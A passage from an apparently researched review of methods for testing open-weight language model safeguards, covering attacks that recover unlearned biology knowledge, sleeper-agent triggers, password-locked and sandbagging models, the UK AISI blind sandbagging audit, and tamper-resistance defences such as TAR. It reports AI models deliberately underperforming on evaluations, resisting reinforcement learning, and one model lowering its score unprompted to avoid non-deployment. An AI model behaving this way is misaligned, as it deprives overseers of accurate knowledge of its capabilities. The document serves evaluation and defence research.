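A tester who uses the original model to attack the unlearned one may accidentally reintroduce the original's knowledge. Łucki's group raised the unlearned RMU model's accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above the original's 64.4%, by removing one direction from the activations in each layer. This required no training or prefix, but they found the directions by comparing the unlearned model's activations with the original's.

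They then repeated the attack without the original model, comparing the unlearned model's activations on hazardous and ordinary questions. The best score was 54.6%, so about 70% of the recovery didn't depend on the original. The remaining ten points may only mean that the original model gives a better estimate of the directions. A direction is also unlikely to store the answers, because the attack removes the same one for every question.

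Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, relied on the original model much more heavily. They studied the part of each layer that many researchers regard as the model's main store of facts. Its output is a weighted sum,

$$M = m\,W_V,$$

where the rows of $W_V$ are vectors fixed in the weights, and the coefficients $m$ depend on the prompt and determine how much of each vector to use. When they put the original vectors back into unlearned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, almost nothing returned: less than 0.001 on a scale where 1 means full recovery. When they copied in the original coefficients from the last two or three layers, recovery reached 0.8 or more. They conclude that unlearning had changed how the model retrieves its knowledge and left the stored knowledge intact.

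The second half of this experiment has the problem that Feng's group describes. The coefficients come from the original model as it processes the same question, so they may already encode the answer, especially so close to the output. The experiment shows that the unlearned model's vectors still work when something else selects them correctly, but not that the unlearned model could ever select them without help.

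### A model that never had the knowledge

The most direct way to tell whether an attack uncovers knowledge or teaches it is to run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge. Any improvement in that model must come from the attack. If the unlearned model improves much more, the difference is a fair estimate of what had remained in its weights. Deeb and Roger made this comparison for birthdays. Feng's group made it for the invented authors and found that the attack was teaching the model the information.

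Such models are harder to find for dangerous biology, but O'Brien's filtered models come close. They are about as large as Zephyr and withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology texts, while Łucki's fine-tuning on five abstracts took 15 steps. The comparison is rough because the models and training settings differed, but the gap is so large that Łucki's attack is very unlikely to have taught the model the capability.

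This comparison relies on how quickly a model relearns. Earlier researchers often treated fast relearning as a sign of hidden knowledge, but Deeb and Roger objected that without a baseline, nobody could say how few steps counted as fast. A model without the knowledge provides that baseline. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) also gives direct evidence that speed reflects prior knowledge. It tracked how fast a model learned the identifier codes of medical terms during fine-tuning. The strongest predictor of fast learning was whether the model already had some knowledge of the code but couldn't reliably produce it.

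A more refined approach measures how much information the model takes in during training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define this quantity as

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on training example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The formula adds up how much worse the model did along the way than it does at the end. Measured in bits, the loss for guessing among four equally likely options is 2. Suppose three models each train on 100 four-option questions:

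| What happens in training | Sum of losses | $n\,L_{\text{test}}$ | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss falls from 2 to 0.5 after one example | 51.5 | 50 | 1.5 bits |
| Loss falls steadily from 2 to 0.5 over all 100 | 125 | 50 | 75 bits |
| Answers are random, so loss stays at 2 | 200 | 200 | 0 bits |

The first two models end up equally good, but the second took in 50 times as much information. Its training probably taught it something, while the first model probably only needed to be shown which of its existing abilities to use. One example can be enough for that. As Donoway and colleagues point out, the right response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem", depending on the task, and one example may show which is wanted.

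*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, tested this measure on several model families and on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. Drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Controlled experiments in the paper linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

A low EDL can still mislead. A model might learn within a few examples that the longest option is usually correct, and its score would then jump after very little training, as it would if the training had uncovered a capability it already had. Donoway's group warns about a related problem, that models quickly learn the format of an answer, and recommends scoring only the answer itself. Scoring this way wouldn't reveal the shortcut, but giving the same training to a model without the knowledge would, because that model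 would learn the shortcut too.

Testers can also set an "injection budget", a fixed limit on how much information the attacker may add, as Feng's group proposes. Fine-tuning can work within a small budget. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap. At 16 bits each, ten weights hold 160 bits, enough to encode the answers to 80 four-option questions. If such an attack recovered several hundred answers on a test like WMDP-Bio, most of them would have to come from the model.

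A budget can also apply to prompts. If a ten-token prompt makes a model reproduce a 100-token passage exactly, most of the passage must come from the model, because the prompt is too short to contain an ordinary passage that long. Feng's group treats success on this test as strong evidence that the information is present, but failure as inconclusive, since a model can encode a fact without having memorised any particular text about it.

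### What this means for the recovered biology scores

The distinction between uncovering and teaching matters less for an open-weight model, because attackers can do both. OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and to gain new skills. The distinction still matters somewhat, because attackers gain less from the model if they have to supply the missing knowledge themselves than if they can restore it with a few harmless texts.

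If people can only prompt a hosted model, a safety test of it should not count knowledge that the attack taught. This casts some doubt on the scores that Che and colleagues recovered by fine-tuning unlearned models on biology papers, since the papers could have taught the models some of the answers. Tampering barely helped the original Llama 3, so the papers added little to what it already knew, but that result doesn't show how much of the same knowledge they could have taught a model that had lost it.

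Their shortest attack, a single training step on harmless texts, is more informative. One step is unlikely to teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions about hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge it recovered was probably already in the model. A tester could check this by training one of O'Brien's filtered models for the same single step and seeing whether its score changes.

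## Whether these attacks find behaviour hidden on purpose

A researcher who hides a skill in a model knows it is there, so an attack that fails to bring out the skill has missed it. Such models can therefore serve as the reference models that Kaur recommends for measuring how often an attack works.

Prompt-based methods did badly on the best-known models with deliberately hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. Reinforcement learning without the trigger largely failed to suppress such behaviour, as Jang, Falck and colleagues note in *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Hubinger's group also tried adversarial training on prompts that brought out the behaviour, but this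 could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe while the hidden behaviour remained.

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it sees its trigger and also, by mistake, on 5% of other prompts. Testers who don't know the trigger find some of these mistakes and train the model to stop making them. The failure rate in their tests falls from 5% to zero, which removes the only sign of a problem they could see, but the model still misbehaves every time the trigger appears. Christiano's pseudo-inputs were a response to the same difficulty, and attacks on a model's internals might also get around it.

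### Password-locked models

Most of the evidence concerns hidden skills, which are easier to measure than hidden misbehaviour. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary isn't, because it supplies the vocabulary. The capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works.

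The training data contains two kinds of example. For a problem $x$, they are

$$(x,\; y_{\text{weak}}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\text{password} + x + \text{password},\; y_{\text{strong}}),$$

where $y_{\text{weak}}$ is an answer from a weak model and $y_{\text{strong}}$ one from a strong model. For programming, Greenblatt's group started with a DeepSeek model of seven billion weights and taught it to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, whenever the password was missing. Typing the password showed how much skill the locked model still had, so the researchers knew how much an attack could recover.

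Fine-tuning the locked models on good answers, without the password, recovered the hidden skill. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. One correct program can't teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning clearly uncovered a skill the model already had. Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a single-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

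Unlocking also spread from one subject to another. In one experiment, each subject had its own password, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on 512 demonstrations from just one. This usually unlocked the other subjects about as well as training on all of them did, although results on the general-knowledge questions varied by subject. Using several passwords had made the locks weaker, which may have helped the unlocking spread.

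But fine-tuning on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the locked ones. So a tester who suspects that a model is hiding its knowledge of biology can't count on finding it by training the model on something unrelated.

### When good demonstrations are missing

Fine-tuning on correct answers requires someone to supply them, which will be difficult if the model is better at the task than any available person or other model. Greenblatt's group simulated this with demonstrations from Llama 7B, which often got the answers wrong. After training, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they could with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Anthropic had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to test Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions one can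 draw from that evaluation.

Good demonstrations can also fail if the model can't imitate them well. The researchers think this probably explains a gap that remained when the model had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code.

Testers who can't write good answers but can recognise them can use reinforcement learning. In one version, researchers had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best attempts, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the programming skill but worked much less well on difficult mathematics, where a model imitating Pythia-1B rarely produces a correct solution. If the locked model solves 5% of problems, each round produces about 32 correct answers. If it solves one in 10,000, 94% of rounds produce none, and in those rounds the model trains on 64 wrong answers.

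A model could resist reinforcement learning by never producing the answers that the training would reward. Jang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-14B to do this on WMDP-Bio. One version gave varying wrong answers, and reinforcement learning raised its score from 25% to over 50%. The same training had no effect on a version that had learned to choose the shortest option. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones, so if all the attempts are the same, it has nothing to reinforce.

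Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the good answers come from outside the model. Another of Jang's models wrote faulty code whenever it detected signs of a safety test. Reinforcement learning did not unlock the most strongly locked version, but about 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning on good solutions from a smaller model did.

Imitation training and reinforcement learning may work best together against sandbagging, which is when a model underperforms on purpose. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that training a model to imitate a weak supervisor's answers broke the habit of underperforming, and reinforcement learning then restored the model's full skill. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit mistakes in the grading. The model was a version of gpt-oss-120b that gave plausible wrong answers up to 90%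 of the time, and its supervisors were much weaker models, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*.

The combination failed when the model could tell training from real use, because it could then do well in training and underperform again in real use. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants the model to do honest work. It matters less to a tester who only wants to know what the model can do, because the skill shows in the training scores as long as someone can grade the answers reliably.

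### Harder locks

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. It also used circuit breaking to make password-locked models harder to unlock. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), this trains the model's internal representations, as well as its output, to differ when the password is missing. Fine-tuning recovered hidden skills on both multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, prompting recovered them only on multiple-choice questions, and steering failed on both.

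Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, blame the failure of steering on the way Hofstätter's group did it. Their own method replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^{*} v.$$

Here $v$ is a vector of length 1 that points from the average activation without the password to the average with it, and $t^{*}$ is the usual value along $v$ when the password is present. The first two terms are the same as in Arditi's method for removing refusals, which sets the value along a direction to 0.

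In a small Qwen model, the value along $v$ was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value reached roughly +31, then rose steeply. Setting the value to 0 therefore recovered only 34% of the lost accuracy on average, while setting it to its unlocked value recovered 98% of it. Across 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, Le and colleagues' method recovered 94 to 101% of the lost accuracy, and fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103%.

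This comparison is too favourable to steering, because $v$ and $t^{*}$ came from activations recorded with the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* notes that "an evaluator who knows the password has no need for elicitation". That paper instead estimates the unlocked activations by starting the model's reply for it, which partly restores the skill. When Le and colleagues didn't use the password at all, they recovered only about 28%. A direction taken from a model prompted to underperform recovered almost nothing in a model that had learned to underperform in training. Fine-tuning on correct answers is still the better method for a tester who doesn't know how the model hides its skill.

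Fine-tuning can also fail to recover a hidden skill. Le's group recreated the password lock made with circuit breaking, and none of their methods, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the lost accuracy. With the password, the same model scored within four percentage points of the original, so a tester who relied on this fine-tuning attack would have missed a skill the model still had. Longer training might have broken the lock. Embedding attacks fitted to each question might have too, since similar attacks have defeated circuit breaking when it is used to protect refusals.

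The scoring method also affects the results. Le's group tested steering on the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter's group had published. Steering seemed to recover 89% of the lost accuracy when Le's group looked only at the most probable answer letter. But much of the model's text was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

### The UK AI Security Institute's blind audit

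In these experiments, the researchers knew that every locked model was hiding something. A real auditor doesn't know this and must catch dishonest models without accusing honest ones. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. Another team had to identify the underperforming models.

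Both underperforming models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar did this on most tests and Oak only on hacking challenges. Oak's "password" was an unusual indentation in the list of available tools. The first team also gave some of the models odd habits to confuse the auditors. The table shows the auditors' stated probability that each model was underperforming on purpose, before and after they were allowed to train the models.

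| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | underperforming on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | underperforming on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | honest, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The rules required the auditors to be at least 90% confident that a model was underperforming if it was, and at most 50% confident if it was honest. After 160 hours of work without training the models, they had identified Oak, one of the two underperforming models, but had wrongly accused all three honest ones. They had also missed Cedar, the other underperforming model, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". After another 80 hours in which they could train the models, they identified Cedar and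 cleared Maple, but they missed Oak and still accused the other two honest models. The rules may have encouraged the auditors to exaggerate their confidence, and five models are too few for reliable detection rates.

The training worked much better than these results suggest. For each test, the auditors fine-tuned the model on one correct demonstration, which raised Cedar's performance to at least the level it reached with its password. They ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges, but Taylor's group later found that it raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed Oak.

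Training also raised the scores of honest models. One of these, Baobab, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it. Their reference model, the honest Llama 3.1 8B, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. These gains may be partly an artefact, because the auditors trained for many passes over the demonstration and kept whichever version scored highest on the test.

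Some of the improvement also came from new learning. Nearly every model became almost perfect at noughts and crosses after one demonstration, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves. Even Oak's gain of about 35 points overstated what it had been hiding, since its password raised its score by only 13 points. A large gain therefore means that the first test underestimated what the model can now do, but the model may not have been underperforming on purpose.

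Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train every model on examples from the test before measuring dangerous capabilities. This is sensible if the aim is a cautious estimate, because training an honest model will at worst make the estimate a little too high. But it doesn't help a developer find out whether a model is deceiving its testers.

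The demonstrations also have to come from the right test. Training Cedar on one science question improved its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help with either.

### Adding noise to the weights

Testing a model by randomly changing its weights requires no demonstrations. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that noise should worsen an honest model's performance, but might disrupt whatever makes a dishonest model underperform before it destroys the underlying skill. They added random numbers to the weights at about 100 strengths, repeated this five times, and divided the best score by the score without noise.

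This ratio ranged from 1 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for models prompted to underperform. It was 3.1 and 5 for two password-locked models. A simple classifier using only the ratio distinguished honest from underperforming models with 96.2% accuracy, including on models it hadn't trained on.

However, the ratio can be high even when the tester has recovered no knowledge. A model that tries to answer every four-option question wrongly might score 5%, well below the 25% it would get by guessing. If noise makes it answer at random, its score rises fivefold. The high ratio is still a sign that something is unusual, but the tester could already see that from a score so far below chance.

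Noise has done worse on models that underperform more subtly. In Taylor's experiments after the audit, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't, and some models improved in both cases. In Le's comparison, noise recovered at most 3% of the lost accuracy on any of the 11 locked models. It did briefly raise the scores of Jang's coding model, but only when the trigger was present. Noise therefore has some use, but it misses far too much to clear a model.

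### Capabilities and dispositions

A capability is something a model can do, and a disposition is something it tends to do in certain circumstances. Password-locked models have hidden capabilities, while Hubinger's models have a hidden disposition to misbehave when a trigger is present. Training affects capabilities and dispositions differently, so good results on one are weak evidence about the other.

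Ordinary training, which minimises the loss $-\log P(y \mid x)$, can push much harder on a password-locked model than on one with a hidden trigger. Suppose a locked model without its password gives a correct program a probability of 0.001. The loss is about 6.9, and the gradient pushes strongly towards the hidden skill. A model with a hidden trigger already behaves well on ordinary prompts. If it gives the good reply a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01, so training on good behaviour hardly changes the model, and none of the examples contain the trigger.

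Planted triggers often survive such training. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), AI agents still obeyed hidden triggers after training on thousands of clean examples, in more than 90% of cases on one test and 100% on another. In *Backdoor4Good* (2026), planted behaviour mostly persisted when the new training data resembled ordinary instructions, but could weaken when the data consisted of code.

A tester could fine-tune the model on bad behaviour instead, but this may create the disposition that the tester is looking for. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned leading models on as few as 36 items from psychological questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. The models then behaved more antisocially on other measures. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses models with emergent misalignment,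 a similar problem in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

Lulla and colleagues conclude that the training activates personas already latent in the models. In one sense that must be right, since 36 questionnaire items contain too little information to teach a model from scratch how a manipulative person behaves. But the model could have learned that from novels. If a small amount of training produces a behaviour, this shows that the model was already able to act that way. It doesn't show that the unaltered model would ever do so by itself.

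Removing refusals is an intermediate case. When six steps of fine-tuning make Llama 2 answer harmful requests, the attack reveals that the model could already write such answers, but it also makes the model less likely to refuse. The result does not show that Llama 2 was deliberately hiding a tendency to help with such requests.

A better test for a disposition changes the model's circumstances, or its beliefs about them, without showing it any bad behaviour. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes such a test for deliberate underperformance. Researchers give the model harmless data-analysis questions with a note saying that a good score will count as evidence that it can falsify research results. They then train it on invented documents that support this claim and see whether its score falls. If the documents don't mention models underperforming, any decision to underperform has to come from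 the model.

Harmful fine-tuning could still provide some evidence about a model's dispositions if testers also applied it to a model known to be clean. If the suspect model became harmful after far fewer steps, that difference would need an explanation. But both models would probably become harmful equally fast, because it takes so little training, and then testers would learn nothing from the comparison.

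### Planted behaviour and behaviour nobody planted

Researchers plant a behaviour by training a model directly to show it, and the result may be quite different from a model that underperforms for its own reasons. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's behaviour but not its beliefs, so password-locked models probably do very little real deceiving, and their locks may be closer to a reflex.

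A behaviour that researchers add at the end of training may be easier to remove than one that develops throughout training. Greenblatt's group tested this with models of 18 million weights that had to apply simple functions to lists of numbers. Models trained with the lock from the beginning took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it in fine-tuning. The difference is modest, but such small models and an artificial task are a weak basis for predictions about large models.

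Planted behaviour may also be easier to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviour and reports that fine-tuning for one narrow purpose leaves signs of that purpose in the activations. An audit method that relies on these signs could do well in experiments but fail on a model that learned the behaviour gradually, along with everything else.

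How researchers plant the behaviour also affects the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 small models that another group had trained to follow secret decision rules, such as when to buy a car. The original training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation. One tool for reading activations tended to recover the secret rules better when a different training method restored more of the models' general ability. So an audit that fails on a damaged model might succeed on an undamaged one, and a realistic test needs models that are normal apart from the planted behaviour.

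The differences could also make real cases easier to catch. Cedar and Oak didn't need to work out when to underperform, because they had been trained when to do it. A model without such training might have to reason about whether it was being tested and what score would look plausible, and an auditor could read that reasoning if the model wrote it down. But reasoning about its situation might also let the model adapt to the auditor's methods, which it couldn't do if it were only repeating a trained response.

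Planted models are therefore more useful for ruling methods out than for approving them. If fine-tuning can't unlock a simple skill that researchers know is there, a developer has little reason to trust the same procedure on a model whose abilities are unknown. If it does unlock the skill, it could still fail on real cases, which might be harder. Methods that rely on visible reasoning are an exception, because they could fail on Cedar and still catch a model that has to think through its deception.

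A little evidence comes from models that nobody trained to underperform. Jang and colleagues found that leading models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back in training if they know enough about how the training works, but they seemed more able to make such plans than inclined to act on them. Tice and colleagues placed Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, in a scenario where it was supposed to do its best on mathematics problems but came across a note saying that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well. Its score fell without any instruction to underperform, and adding noise to its weights restored its full performance.

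## Whether any model can pass, and what training against the attacks achieves

Critics of the white-box standard point out that if attacks on a model's internals break every safeguard, a failure provides little information about the particular model. The tests are still worth running if some models pass, or if some take much more effort to break than others.

### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

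TamperBench is the broadest comparison so far. Hossain and colleagues tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, and every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one of them. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one optimises embeddings. The researchers tried 40 combinations of settings, such as different learning rates, for each attack on each model, or about 7,500 attacks in all. They reported the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. For example, a model that scored 50% before the attack had to score at least 45% afterwards.

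Without this cap, the search can select models that the attack has ruined. Qwen3-8B scored 59% on MMLU-Pro before tampering. When the search maximized only the harm score, full fine-tuning reduced the MMLU-Pro score to 18%. A badly damaged model can still score high on StrongREJECT by giving specific, confident instructions that wouldn't work, but an attacker who wants a useful assistant gains little from it.

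Even with the cap, the worst scores of undefended models with seven or eight billion weights all fell between 0.86 and 0.90, too narrow a range to rank them. Tampering also hid differences that were obvious beforehand. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering, but afterwards it scored about the same as models that had started out far safer.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, and they did little better. The best of them lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. The cap hardly constrains an attacker here, because the attacked model only has to keep nine tenths of that already reduced score.

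Hossain and colleagues did find differences between models when they weakened the attack, limiting it to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. Qwen3-8B reached a harm score of 0.56 without a defence, but only 0.07 with Booster, which is meant to reduce the effect of harmful training steps. Booster's score was this low even after the researchers searched again for the best attack within the same limits. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model in this comparison scored at least 0.82. Booster would therefore be no use against someone who has downloaded the weights, but it might help a provider whose fine-tuning service screens out most harmful examples.

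### Training against perturbed activations

At each step of latent adversarial training, an attacker searches for the most damaging perturbation within a size limit, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. In the version that Casper and colleagues used, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

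As before, $f_\theta$ is the lower layers, $g_\theta$ is the upper layers and $\delta_i$ is the perturbation, while $y_i$ is the good reply. The developer tries to keep $y_i$ probable despite the perturbation, which the attacker chooses to make it improbable. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an attacker that aims for a particular bad reply.

The earlier toy model, which refuses as long as $s = 2 - (e_1 + e_2)$ is above 0, shows how such training can add a safety margin without removing the model's ability to comply. The token at $(1,0)$ gives $s = 1$. A perturbation of length 1 can lower $s$ by up to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the model complies. If training raises the 2 in the formula to 2.5, the worst perturbation of that length leaves $s$ at 0.09 and the model refuses. But a perturbation of length 1.1 still makes it comply. Editing the weights also still works, although the attacker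 now has to lower the constant by 1.6 instead of 1.1 to make the model comply with the unperturbed token.

In real models, the margin helps against prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests, with and without perturbations of its embeddings and activations, and then measured how often other attacks succeeded:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With perturbations |
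|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many harmful examples in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The perturbations lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 63.9% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, the method needed about 700 times fewer runs of the model than R2D2, a defence that trains directly against GCG suffixes. It did not make models impossible to jailbreak, and the researchers succeeded with a request that began as a question about twentieth-century history.

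This experiment matters for hosted models because training the model to resist internal attacks also made it more resistant to prompts, even though the training included none of the attacks in the table. That is better evidence of a shared weakness than a correlation between two kinds of attack would be. However, the Llama 3 results don't separate the effects of perturbing activations and perturbing embeddings, and most of the improvement against GCG came from refusal training alone.

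The method also did well against hidden triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that another group had trained to give harmful answers when the prompt contained a secret keyword. They trained each model to prefer harmless replies, without using the keyword. A separate model then scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. When the prompt contained the keyword "SpyL4bb", the score rose from −7.0 to −1.3 after ordinary training and to 2.8 after training with perturbed activations. Ordinary training strengthened one of the other triggers, whereas training with perturbed activations greatly weakened all five.

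This is the result Christiano and Jermyn had hoped for, since the developers never needed to find the trigger. But they did need to know roughly what the bad behaviour looked like, because the attacks were aimed at producing harmful replies. When Casper and colleagues trained Llama 2 against attacks with no specific target, latent attacks removed planted triggers better than embedding attacks with one dataset and worse with another, and in some runs both methods made the triggers stronger. A developer who doesn't know what a trigger does therefore can't rely on this training to remove it.

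Resistance to retraining improved much less. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to unlearn biology and hacking knowledge, then retrained it repeatedly on two texts for up to 20 steps. The retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost score when the unlearning had not used latent attacks, and 59.9% when it had. A stronger attack may erase even that advantage. In Che's experiment, the best tampering attack recovered more biology knowledge from the model trained with RMU and latent adversarial training than from the one trained with RMU alone.

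### Redirected activations and rehearsed attacks

O'Brien and colleagues explain that circuit-breaker training keeps a model's activations on harmless text as they were and pushes its activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones. For example, an original activation of $(3, 4)$ could become $(-4, 3)$, which has no component in the old direction. The later layers then can't turn the changed activations into a sensible harmful answer.

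Circuit breakers work well against many jailbreak prompts and barely affect ordinary conversation, but they do not withstand fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied five fine-tuning attacks to several defended models and then tested them with jailbreak prompts. The average attack success rate was 84.8% for Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers and 72.5% for the ordinary version.

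Their own method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), rehearses the fine-tuning attack during training. The developer starts with a model that has already unlearned the hazardous knowledge. At each step, the program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps as an attacker would, and measures how dangerous the copy has become. It then adjusts the original so that the next attack will achieve less:

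$$\min_\theta \;\; \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{danger}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term averages over different simulated attacks, and the second rewards the model for staying the same on harmless text. Calculating exactly how a small change in the starting weights affects the result of 64 training steps would take a lot of computation, so TAR computes the gradient at the end of the attack and applies it to the starting weights, as if the attack always moved them by the same amount.

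When Tamirisa and colleagues used the attacker's loss as the danger measure and rewarded the model for keeping it high, the model learned to make the loss spike in the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. They therefore rewarded high entropy on hazardous text instead, meaning that the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over many possible next tokens. In their simulations, this held the attacker back for all 64 steps.

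Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, biology scores after the attack averaged 35.2% for TAR and 64.9% for RMU. TAR lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, in addition to the loss of fluency Che's group measured.

### What outside retests found

An early version of the TAR paper reported resistance to fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR and representation noising, a defence that pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise.

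The first change in the retest was to run each attack five times with different random choices. In the original TAR paper, two of the three attacks retested had left the model's biology score at the level of guessing, and the third had raised it to about 45%. In the retest, the best of five runs exceeded 60% for all three. An attacker can retry a failed attack, and one that works one time in four has a 76% chance of working at least once in five attempts. A developer who runs it only once can easily be too optimistic.

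They then looked at why TAR sometimes worked. The gradients were enormous during the first few steps of an attack, and probably changed the weights so much that the model broke before it could relearn anything. TAR's developers had noticed a similar failure with their earlier danger measure. An attacker can avoid breaking the model by starting with very small steps and gradually increasing them, as is common in ordinary training. With 100 such warm-up steps and gradually smaller steps afterwards, the attack reliably recovered most of the biology score.

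Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the model. Qi and colleagues also recovered most of TAR's biology score by fine-tuning on the retain set, the texts whose subjects the model was meant to remember. Some of that recovery could be relearning, because an early version of the set contained biology texts by mistake and the retest may have used that version. The result for representation noising is clearer, since 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions.

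One version of TAR failed without an attack. Its score rose from about 25% to over 45% when the researchers put the questions in Llama's normal chat format and read the answers from the full replies. A corrected version fixed this, but it often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense, and it scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama.

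Averaging the results across attacks had also hidden the defence's weak point. Two of the 28 attacks in the early TAR paper used LoRA, and the developers' own results showed that these largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks leave a model at 28% and two raise it to 65%, the average is still under 31%, even though an attacker would use one of the two that work. The current version of the paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

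Such corrections are common. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review led by Stephen Casper, which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the most that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred. Careful, honest developers can still report figures that are too high because, as with prompt tests, further testing can only make a model look worse, here by lowering the number of steps known to break it. Any published figure for tamper resistance is therefore an upper limit, and outside testers are more likely to think of attacks the developers overlooked.

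### Less to uncover

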